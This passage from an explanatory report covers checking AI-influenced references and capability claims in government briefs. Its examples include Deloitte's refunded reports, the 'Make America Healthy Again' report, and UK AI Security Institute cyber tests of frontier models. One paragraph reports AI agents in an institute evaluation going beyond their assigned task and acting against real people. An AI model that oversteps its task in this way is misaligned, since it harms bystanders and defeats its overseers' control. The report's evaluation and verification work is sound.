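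The rate of false alarms also affects how much work a tool saves. If GPTZero performed on the 492 footnotes as it did in its own tests, it would flag about 27, two of them wrongly. At the rates that Badalova and Mayr measured, RefChecker would flag about 260, about 236 of them wrongly. Someone would have to check more than half of the footnotes by hand.

The AI conference ICLR had this problem when it screened submissions for 2026. Its system had a "significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). For example, it flagged real references whose foreign-language titles authors had translated into English. The organisers rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

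### Checking a sample

An office that can't check every reference can check a random sample. If 5% of a long list is false, checking 59 references gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^59). At five minutes each, this takes about five hours, compared with 41 hours for all 492. An aide with one hour could check 12, which gives a 46% chance.

The number of references to check depends mainly on how common false ones are. If only 1% of a long list are false, a reviewer must check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one. A shorter list requires fewer checks because each reference is a larger share of the total. South Africa's draft policy had at least six false references among 67, and a random check of 26 would have had a 95% chance of finding one.

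The sample has to be random across the whole list, because false references can come in clumps and a reader who checks only the first page may miss them all. Finding no false references in a sample of 59 doesn't prove that every reference exists, because a list with 5% false references would pass this test about one time in twenty. If the sample contains a false reference, the office should check the rest.

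A random sample can also miss the most important footnote. Ali and Elawady's approach of starting with the central claims is better for protecting a particular decision, but it gives no estimate of the overall error rate. An office with enough time should use both methods.

### Sources that the databases don't cover

The databases behind these tools mainly list scholarly works, but officials cite many other kinds of sources. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examined Overton, a database of policy documents, and found that only 4.7% of government documents cited any scholarly work. Many of the others had no references that Overton could trace, so this doesn't mean that 95% relied on web pages. Still, a tool that searches only journals will be of little use for checking much of what governments publish.

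Researchers often leave such sources out of their audits. The Columbia University audit of biomedical papers, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, most of which were websites, books and reports. Three reviewers who did not know the system's verdicts confirmed 91% of its findings in a sample, but the audit did not measure how many false references the system missed. İlter also excluded web pages, software and model cards, which are similar to the system cards that a brief about a frontier model should rely on. To check a system card, a reader has to go to the developer's website or an archived copy of it.

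The databases may omit works in other languages or list them under a different title. Vague references are even harder to check, because a footnote that gives only "industry report, 2025" could match hundreds of documents or none. The right verdict in such cases is "cannot be checked", and the office can ask the author for a copy of the source.

A reference can also pass all five steps and still not support the sentence that cites it. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, makes this point about academic search tools. The Quillon-3 brief's misattributed citation of the system card, for example, would pass them all.

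### Why AI-text detectors are less useful

These detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage, which is little evidence of whether its sources exist. Bienz and colleagues give the example of a researcher who runs a valid experiment, has a model turn the notes into a paragraph, and checks the result. A detector might correctly flag that paragraph even though nothing is wrong with it. Conversely, it would find nothing if a person wrote every sentence but pasted in a chatbot's list of references.

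The second case may be common. GPTZero's Edward Tian told Fortune (2026) that around half of the NeurIPS papers with false citations were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. If so, even a perfect detector of AI prose would have missed many of the others. GPTZero scans papers for false citations and AI-written text separately. Badalova and Mayr consider general text detectors unsuitable for finding false references because these detectors don't look the references up.

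ICLR used both text detectors and reference checkers, and gave their results different weight. It called text detectors "far from perfect", and when two of them rated a peer review as entirely AI-written, it only told the person overseeing the paper to consider this as one sign of quality. But it rejected papers with false references once people had confirmed that the references were false. Nobody can confirm a detector's score by looking something up, as they can with a reference.

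## Checking claims about model capabilities

A claim can contradict the source it cites even when the reference has the right title, authors and link. On 29 June 2026, the University of Hawaiʻi Economic Research Organization (UHERO) published a report by the economist Michael Roberts on whether the island of Oʻahu should burn natural gas instead of oil to lower its electricity costs. Roberts concluded that large solar farms would be cheaper. After the local utility pointed out that Roberts had mislabelled some of its solar contracts, he added to the corrected version that mainland contract prices for solar power with storage had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had in fact doubled. The error came from an AI assistant's incorrect summary of a study by Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report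 came from AI* (2026).

Roberts's admission confirms that AI was involved. The study is real, but the claim was misattributed to it. Roberts missed the error despite being an expert, and said of the assistant's text, "It looked right to me." Anyone who opened the study and compared the prices for 2018 and 2024 would have seen the error.

The AI error entered the report only with the correction, so it can't have shaped the original conclusion. Roberts then audited the whole report and found other mistakes, including one that had inflated the cost of the proposed gas plant. He withdrew the report on 7 July but still expects its main conclusion to stand. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026) mentions "identified errors" but not AI. The state energy office, HSEO, advised against using the report for major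 planning decisions, but its reasons concerned matters such as reliability and land use.

State officials, on the other side of the same debate, had also made a mistake. For more than a year they had argued that imported gas would save money, using a study whose spreadsheet left out the cost of the gas. Maui Now calls this a $1 billion mistake. In both cases, someone had to trace a number to its source to find the error.

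### Tracing one claim

The same kind of check works for a claim about a frontier model:

1. State the claim precisely, with the model, version, date, task and test conditions.
2. Trace it to the document or measurement in which it first appeared.
3. Ask whether the people who made it could have known.
4. Read the caveats, including any that suggest the result is too low.
5. Look for an independent measurement.
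6. Write the strongest sentence the evidence allows, and state how much confidence it deserves.

A sentence in a brief such as "Claude Mythos Preview can carry out a corporate network attack unaided" is too vague to check. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, if the tasks resemble those in the institute's own set.

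Results published under one model name can come from different versions of the model, so it matters which version was tested. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at results from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version on 7 April, which Epoch AI calls the "April" version. But the UK institute's April results come from the early checkpoint, and its May results come from the April version.

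The next step is to find the claim's origin. The Computing headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* attributes the word "unprecedented" to the institute, but the word doesn't appear in the institute's April post. It may come from a spokesperson or another document. A brief should leave the word out until someone finds it in one of those sources.

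The gentic.news article *UK AI Safety Institute*, which is labelled "AI-Generated", credits the institute with finding that AI's cyber capability doubles every 4.5 months. In a repost on a site for programmers, gentic.news names a post on X by the researcher Ethan Mollick as the source. The institute's own estimate from February 2026 was 4.7 months. The difference hardly matters, since it means growth of about 5.9 times a year instead of 6.3. More seriously, the institute was measuring the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable or dangerous.

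The claim about network attacks comes from the institute's April post. The institute had access to Mythos, built the simulated network and counted the steps completed, so it could know what happened in its tests, but those tests could not show how the model would perform against a real company.

### What the UK institute found

The 73% success rate on expert-level challenges comes from self-contained exercises that test particular skills, so it is only weak evidence of the ability to attack a network. The relevant test is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation described earlier, which Mythos completed in three of ten attempts.

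Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The stronger version succeeded six times out of ten, which is compatible with a rate of 26% to 88%. Chance alone could easily explain that difference (p = 0.37), although the stronger version also completed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower. These ranges apply only to further attempts on the same network and don't measure how much the success rate would vary from one company to another.

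A 30% success rate can still be serious. An attacker who could make three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). But in a company with a working security team, the first failure might alert someone who could stop the next attempt.

The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network, so "unaided" can only mean that nobody helped it after that. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-defended company.

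Other conditions may have made the result too low. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Reports of failures therefore also need to state the test conditions. In April, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, and the AI Security Institute warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

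### Looking for a second measurement

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This is good evidence that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting known flaws. It is only partly independent of the network result, because the index includes the institute's simulations, which account for part of Mythos's lead.

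CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks developed by Irregular, is closer to what is needed. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Epoch AI took these figures from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5, so they are only partly independent of the developer.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that Mythos was a leap in *finding* flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A brief that calls Mythos a leap in "finding and exploiting" flaws therefore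 combines a doubtful claim with a well-supported one.

The strongest sentence the evidence allows is something like this:

In tests reported in May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in six of ten attempts. Testers gave the model a goal and access to the network, then provided no further help.

That sentence deserves high confidence. The institute also concluded in April that Mythos was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access. This inference is reasonable, but it deserves only moderate confidence because it goes a step beyond what the tests measured. The tests don't support any firm statement about well-defended companies.

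In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two newer OpenAI models had beaten a harder simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. The institute hasn't yet tested other developers' models on it, so the result can't be used to rank Mythos. But a brief that presented the spring results as the limit of what AI can do would now be badly out of date.

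The December result should be reported with its test conditions. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The widely quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, while its median was 15.4 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects coverage that compared those five hours with five months of human work. The institute had spent the five months building the network, not trying to break into it.

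### When the answer is "not publicly known"

Checking the claim that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters is much quicker. A checker first needs to clarify whether the number means all the parameters or only those active for each token. The number traces back to rumours that followed the March leak, from people who gave no basis for it. Anthropic hasn't published a parameter count, so the check stops at the third step, and the right entry in a brief is "not publicly known".

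Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's size from how fast it writes. To produce a token, the hardware normally has to read every active parameter from memory, so

active parameters ≤ memory speed ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter).

Suppose Quillon-3 writes 100 tokens a second for each user, on servers that can read 24 trillion bytes a second. The hardware can then read at most 240 billion bytes for each token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model has at most 240 billion active parameters. The limit is 120 billion at two bytes per parameter and 480 billion at half a byte. Outsiders usually don't know the storage format or the exact hardware.

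The limit can also fail because some developers use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Each reading of the parameters can then yield several tokens, so the model could be larger than the formula allows. If the model were looped, as OpenMythos supposes, the hardware might read the same parameters many times per token, and anyone using a simple estimate would mistake the repeated readings for extra parameters. Price is another clue to size, since a very large model is expensive to run, but a company can sell at a loss or charge a high margin.

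The top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o was four times the bottom, even though anyone could use the model and time its responses. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, which is one reason to give wide ranges. The conflicting industry estimates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are another. An official who needs a number should record the range, the method and the date, and avoid decisions that depend on where in the range the true value falls.

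### How intelligence agencies describe their sources

*ICD 203*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Relevant factors include a source's expertise, motives, possible bias and access to the information, as well as the age of the information. The directive dates from 2007 and was last approved in June 2023, according to the *IC Analytic Standards* page.

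A companion directive, ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a combination of citations, source descriptors and source summary statements. A descriptor describes the type and quality of the source behind a claim, while a summary statement assesses the evidence as a whole. For Quillon-3's hacking tests, a one-line descriptor would give a legislator far more information than a footnote number. It might read, "The developer ran these tests itself, has a commercial interest in the results, and last revised them in April."

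A more specific standard, ICS 206-01, covers open sources. The current version dates from December 2024, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Pangea Research describes it as the standard for how analysts document their use of an AI tool, which the two directives don't cover.

ODNI also has analysts keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, with "likely" meaning 55% to 80%, while confidence depends on the evidence behind the judgement. An analyst could judge it likely that Mythos would succeed against a particular weakly defended company, but have low confidence because the evidence comes from a few simulated networks. A reader who saw only "likely" would not know how easily one new test could change the estimate.

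NATO forces and many police services use a separate scale, often called the Admiralty Code, which grades a source with a letter and its information with a number:

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
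| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The two grades are separate because good sources can pass on bad information. Microsoft's researchers might get a B on language models in general, but their figure of 20 billion parameters for ChatGPT would get a 6 because they had no direct knowledge of the model's size. An unknown blogger graded F might accurately copy a test result that two laboratories had confirmed, and that result would get a 1.

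Two analysts using the scale can reasonably give the same source different letters, and a 1 is meaningful only if the confirming sources are independent. The Cloud Security Alliance's note on Mythos contains both accurate test results and a misattributed claim about government policy, so the number should apply to each claim, not to the whole document. A chatbot's answer is best graded by the documents it leads to.

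### How far to trust developers and testers

The developer chooses the tests in a system card, runs many of them and decides what to publish. It has conflicting interests, because impressive hacking results advertise a model and can justify restricting access to it, while weak ones make it easier to argue for a wide release. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos themselves and that it was unclear what part humans had played. The UK institute's tests partly addressed that objection, but they didn't show how Anthropic had found the flaws it publicised.

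Statements that go against a developer's interests deserve more weight, because a company that only wanted to impress would probably leave them out. Anthropic disclosed that two bugs accounted for almost all of Mythos Preview's successes against Firefox, which made the headline success rate less impressive. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, in the card for Mythos 5, described the model as "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview" on tests of skills like exploit development.

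Cards also change after release, as the correction to the Mythos card on 8 April showed. A brief should give the date of the version it used, and the office should keep a copy.

Outside testers have less stake in the result but depend on developers for access. A developer can decide which version they get, when they get it, and whether its safeguards are on. The UK institute first had only the weaker checkpoint of Mythos, so its April results understated the capabilities of the version that partners were using. When the institute tests a model with the safeguards off, it measures what the model can do rather than what a member of the public could get the model to do.

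In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, going beyond their assigned task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was able to resume most evaluation activity by 1 October. A lack of published results from those weeks may reflect the pause and is not evidence that a model is safe.

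The AI Security Institute can now check claims about chemistry and biology, hacking, and how long a model can work by itself, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers all three. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. The institute calculates from METR's results that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. METR used different tasks, so the agreement supports the trend.

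The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is under orders not to publish its reports, may still be able to share results with officials. These tests measure what a model does, so they cannot establish its parameter count or architecture. They are also a limited guide to practical use. The UK government says in *When AI leaves the lab* that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of how models perform in the real world, and it describes trials in its own cyber defence.

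### Letting an AI tool do the tracing

An AI tool can save time by finding the likely origin of a claim, listing the versions of a document and collecting its caveats. It is less dependable at judging whether the claim is true. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), which appears to be an AI-assisted fact check, assessed a description of ICD 203. It rejected "remote" as the name of the lowest probability band and gave "almost no chance" as the correct term, but the directive uses both as alternatives. The check expressed high confidence and relied on a government web page about the standards, which it called the authoritative text.

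This is a single case, and the AI involvement is an inference. The larger tests described earlier are a better reason for caution, because even the best models often cited pages that didn't support their claims.

It is safer to ask the tool for the exact passage behind a claim, with its location, and have a person judge the claim. A text search can confirm within seconds that the passage is in the document. If Roberts had asked for the 2018 and 2024 prices and looked them up in the Berkeley Lab study, he could have seen that the price had doubled. A genuine passage can still mislead if the caveat comes three paragraphs later, so when a decision depends on the claim, someone has to read the rest of the page.

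## Disclosure rules, contracts and penalties

Michael Roberts withdrew the Oʻahu electricity report and admitted AI's part in it. Other institutions have replaced a file online, repaid part of a fee, rewritten their contracts or had to defend their references in court. Their documents covered health, welfare and education, but an office that published a false brief on a frontier AI model could face the same consequences.

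### Replacing or removing the report

In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which had "oaicite" markers in its footnotes. A review counted 522 references in the first version, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now*. The news site NOTUS found at least seven faulty references. Four cited papers that don't exist and three misdescribed real ones, according to Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the government posted a revised version within hours, according to iAfrica.

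The revision changed more than the formatting:

| Claim in the first version, citing a nonexistent paper | Claim in the revised version |
|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | 21% and 17%, from a 2024 report by the health research group KFF |
| Doctors overprescribe drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases | There is evidence that doctors overprescribe oral corticosteroids for mild asthma (no figures) |
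| Advertising of antidepressants for teenagers leads parents to make inappropriate requests | Advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use of psychiatric drugs, from a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |

The anxiety and depression figures were about right despite the invented source. The asthma figures had no such support, and the doctor named as first author of the invented paper called them an overgeneralisation of his research. The drafters kept a version of the advertising claim and cited a study whose newest data was 24 years old.

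Replacing a file fixes the errors that outsiders have already found. It doesn't help people who copied the asthma figures from the first version unless someone tells them what changed. It also doesn't explain what caused the errors. The health department did not reply to PolitiFact, so the markers remain the main evidence of AI use.

The World Bank instead took down *Nourishing Tomorrow*, its March 2025 report on obesity and food systems in South Asia. Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore, had noticed suspicious references in it. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* found that 14 of 148 academic references were to papers that don't exist. Its reporters also checked 32 of the 218 references to reports, policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. The authors did not explain how this had happened, so AI involvement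 is only an inference.

The Bank promised to republish the report with a note describing any corrections. The note would help anyone who had cited the first version only if they came back to look. People had already downloaded the report 133 times, and a publisher usually can't contact them.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system it uses to automate welfare penalties. The department allowed Deloitte to use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. In a letter of 2 September 2025 to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had also used AI for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing their source list and draft citations in the right style. Staff reviewed the output but missed some errors.

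The published report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five different pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, which fits Deloitte's account, because a model told to complete a vague reference to a blog post could easily turn it into a book. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the academic who raised the alarm, Deloitte had used the article to justify a point about software design, while Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare, a problem that correcting the title would not fix.

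Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 price, or about 22%. Official correspondence in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) shows that the department demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. In October, Finance officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded $97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). News reports disagree about the amount, and iAfrica gives it as $290,000. That is probably the full price in US dollars, since Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, calls the Australian review "a $290,000 report".

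The department had a strong case for repayment because the final instalment depended on the report meeting professional standards. A client that pays everything before checking the references gives up that advantage. A refund this size may still be a weak deterrent. If a full reference check cost the firm A$8,000 and the only penalty were the A$97,587 refund, skipping the check would save money whenever the chance of getting caught was below about 8%. If the firm had to repay the full A$440,000, the threshold would be below 2%. This calculation ignores the damage to the firm's reputation, which could easily cost more than the refund.

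The correspondence also shows how disclosure can fail. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of "the nature and cause of the errors". The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told it that AI had caused them. The department also said Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

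When Deloitte sent the corrected report, it said it had added a disclosure about the code-analysis tool, but its list of changes included none about the AI that had completed the citations. A reader could therefore learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not that AI had produced false references.

Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. An academic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". The academic objected that AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte's letter describes a narrower role, with AI supporting the analysis of code, so the false footnotes alone don't show whether the recommendations were sound.

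### Newfoundland and Labrador's new clause

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health workforce plan, for which it paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million. That November the news outlet The Independent reported that the plan cited invented papers, including some used to support its cost-effectiveness analyses. One supposed author, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six co-authors listed with her. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said that AI was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations".

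The contract, which Newfoundland and Labrador signed in 2023, had no terms on AI. The province paid in eight instalments, and in March 2026 it was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*.

The province changed its contract templates on 2 December, ten days after the story appeared, and introduced revised bidding forms on 15 January 2026. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* quotes the main terms. Bidders must declare "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" in producing what they deliver. The province may assess AI risks before or after awarding a contract, and suppliers must restrict or disable AI features when it asks. Barry Petten, the minister responsible, said the province could also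 audit a supplier's use of AI.

Few other provinces had gone as far. Alberta asked suppliers to be able to explain their use of AI and keep records in case of an audit, while Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia required openness about AI in information technology contracts. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions.

The clause gives officials a reason to ask about AI before work begins and a right to review its use later, but none of the quoted terms requires anyone to check references. A bidder may not know when it bids that someone will use a chatbot to tidy the footnotes two years later. The form asks about "potential" uses, so cautious firms may list every use they can think of.

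A clause for suppliers also doesn't cover mistakes that officials make. Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year education plan also contained false references, and its authors said the errors had probably entered after they gave their draft to the government. The education department later seemed to confirm this. The province's general AI policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, covers government employees as well as consultants and vendors, but someone has to enforce it.

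Professional discipline has achieved little so far. The province's accounting regulator opened an investigation into Deloitte after a resident complained (The Independent, *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*). In August 2026 the regulator said it could not investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the plan (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). Internal emails show that Deloitte helped write the government's response to The Independent's investigation (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Audit rights have little effect if the client prefers to work with its contractor on managing the story instead of using them.

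### The ruling on teen pregnancy grants

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new rules for grants to prevent teen pregnancy. Recipients would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. Judge Christopher Cooper declined to restore grants that HHS had already ended, because it was unclear whether the court had the power to do so.

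Judge Cooper wrote that HHS had cited studies on body literacy that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in question. The judge called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The judge was describing how the references looked at an early stage of the case and did not find that HHS had used AI, so AI involvement remains an inference.

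The details come from a sworn declaration by Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who checked the seven citations on body literacy. Two appeared to be invented. Three named real authors but credited their work to journals that had not published it. Talmor also found that the real articles HHS might have meant did not support its claims. For example, one that HHS cited for a point about adolescents' sexual decisions was about infection rates among adults with several partners. Crosscheck's summary that the judge "found HHS built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist" is too strong, because only two of the seven appear to be wholly invented and Cooper wrote "appear".

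The policy had other weaknesses. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Cooper found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious", partly because its terms were too vague to follow. By law, most of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", yet HHS had noted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. With these other weaknesses, it is impossible to say whether the false references affected the result.

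Crosscheck points out that the false references appeared exactly where HHS needed evidence and had little. Asking a chatbot for supporting studies would naturally produce this pattern, though nobody has shown that this happened at HHS. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told PolitiFact that models often invent a reference when they find no match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point".

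The court acted 57 days after HHS issued the rules, which is fast for litigation. But to sue, the plaintiffs needed lawyers, evidence of harm and a decision with legal consequences. A background brief on a frontier model usually has no legal consequences, so a court would be likely to consider it only if an agency relied on it for a rule. Even then, the court would ask whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself. A false footnote in a rule with plenty of other support might not be enough to overturn it.

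### Mandatory disclosure

George proposes clearer standards that reward researchers for disclosing AI use. Researchers wouldn't have to share every prompt, only enough information for readers to decide how far to trust the work. Some public bodies already require disclosure, including ENISA, which adopted its policy after correcting its reports. According to George, the US Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to adopt AI faster while keeping minimum safeguards for high-impact systems. Those safeguards may not cover a chatbot used to format footnotes, since it may not count as high-impact.

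Disclosures are easy to lose when people copy a claim, as happened to the blogger's AI notice in the Quillon-3 example. Putting the notice in the recommended citation and marking each unchecked claim would both help, but a writer who paraphrases the claim and drops the footnote would still lose the disclosure.

Firms that disclose their AI use may also lose trust. Suppose 100 firms each deliver one report, and 50 of them use AI. Serious errors affect 20% of the AI-assisted reports and 10% of the others. If only half of the firms using AI disclose it, their 25 reports include five bad ones, or 20%. The other 75 reports include ten bad ones, or about 13%. Clients would be right, on average, to trust the disclosed reports less, but the firms that hid their AI use benefit from being grouped with firms that didn't use it.

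Mandatory disclosure removes that advantage only if someone can detect false declarations, which AI-text detectors can't do reliably. If nearly every firm ticks "yes", the client will learn almost nothing from the answer. A business professor at Memorial University told The Canadian Press that governments should assume consultants are using AI and state in the contract which uses they allow.

A more useful declaration would describe how the firm checked the report. A legislator learns more from "An analyst opened all 60 sources and found the supporting passage in 57" than from "AI assisted with this report". Firms that check their work could also use such a declaration to stand out, whether or not they use AI, and a client could test it by asking for a few of the passages.

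### Named reviewers and archived copies

That kind of declaration needs someone who is accountable for it. A public policy scholar at Carleton University, quoted by Medicine Hat News (2025), said that a federal employee who submitted work based on false evidence would face a reprimand "at the very least". Consultants' reports, however, often carry only the firm's name and don't identify who wrote them.

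Naming a report's authors doesn't ensure that anyone checks its sources. The World Bank's report had four named authors, and all of Deloitte's Australian team had received training on checking AI output against its sources. Deloitte's chief executive later apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", according to Deloitte (2025). It would be better to record who opened each source, when, and where they found the supporting passage. For the Quillon-3 brief, someone would have had to find a sentence in the system card reporting that the model failed all of its hacking tests, and the card contains no such sentence.

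Such a log could also show whether an error entered before or after a handover. Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan left its authors to argue about that afterwards. The main objection is that managers may give the job to a junior employee with no time to do it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. A manager who sets the deadline should therefore sign too.

Archiving a cited web page takes less work. It can be done in a few seconds, and the person doing it will notice if the page doesn't exist. In the teen pregnancy opinion, Cooper gives archived links beside the original addresses of government web pages. An archived copy also preserves the version the writer used, which matters when developers revise their system cards. PolitiFact was able to link to an archived copy of the children's health report after the government replaced it.

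An archived page may still not support the sentence that cites it. Paywalls prevent some pages from being archived, and defence analysts may not want a public archive to record what they are reading, so they would need a private one.

### Audits before publication

George suggests that governments require reference audits before they publish research, as they require financial audits for budgets. Academic publishers already share screening systems, such as the STM Integrity Hub, and the volunteer Black Spatula Project uses AI to look for errors in published papers.

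Auditing the references in a large report costs little relative to the report's price. Checking whether 522 references exist, at five minutes each, would take about 44 hours. At C$100 an hour, that is C$4,350, or 0.3% of what Newfoundland and Labrador paid for its health plan. Reading each source to see whether it supports the claim might take 20 minutes, or 174 hours in total, which would cost about 1.1% of the plan's price. An audit is harder for an aide with 60 references and only an hour, since checking that the references exist would alone take five hours. For short briefs, an office would have to limit the audit to the claims that matter most.

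Checking a random 28 of the 148 academic references in the World Bank report would have given a 95% chance of finding a nonexistent paper. For the same chance with the children's health report, someone would have had to check 275 of its 522 references, more than half, if the four known invented papers were the only ones.

It also matters who does the audit, because an auditor whom the client chooses has less reason to overlook a mistake than the firm that wrote the report. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called a "comprehensive independent review" of the Australian report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records that another corrected version replaced the report on 3 February 2026. The page doesn't specify the corrections, so they may have been minor.

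### Technical staff

An audit can confirm that a source contains a claim without showing that the claim makes sense. George wants governments to employ trained reviewers and technologists who can work between policymakers and the models they use. When checking a claim about frontier models, such a person would know that an exact parameter count for Mythos needs an explanation, and would ask which version of a model produced a hacking result.

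Australian officials evidently needed more help of this kind. The employment department learned of the problem with the references from a journalist's enquiry, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's report. The finance department learned of it from news coverage. In Canada, the province spent C$1.6 million on one health plan, enough to pay a reviewer C$120,000 a year for 13 years.

The price comparison is a little unfair, because a reviewer can't write a workforce plan alone. Small offices also rarely commission anything that expensive, and may do better to share a central team. Specialists in frontier models are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can.

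Even experts need to check sources, as Roberts found. Technical staff would need time to open the sources and permission to delay a brief when they find a problem with one.
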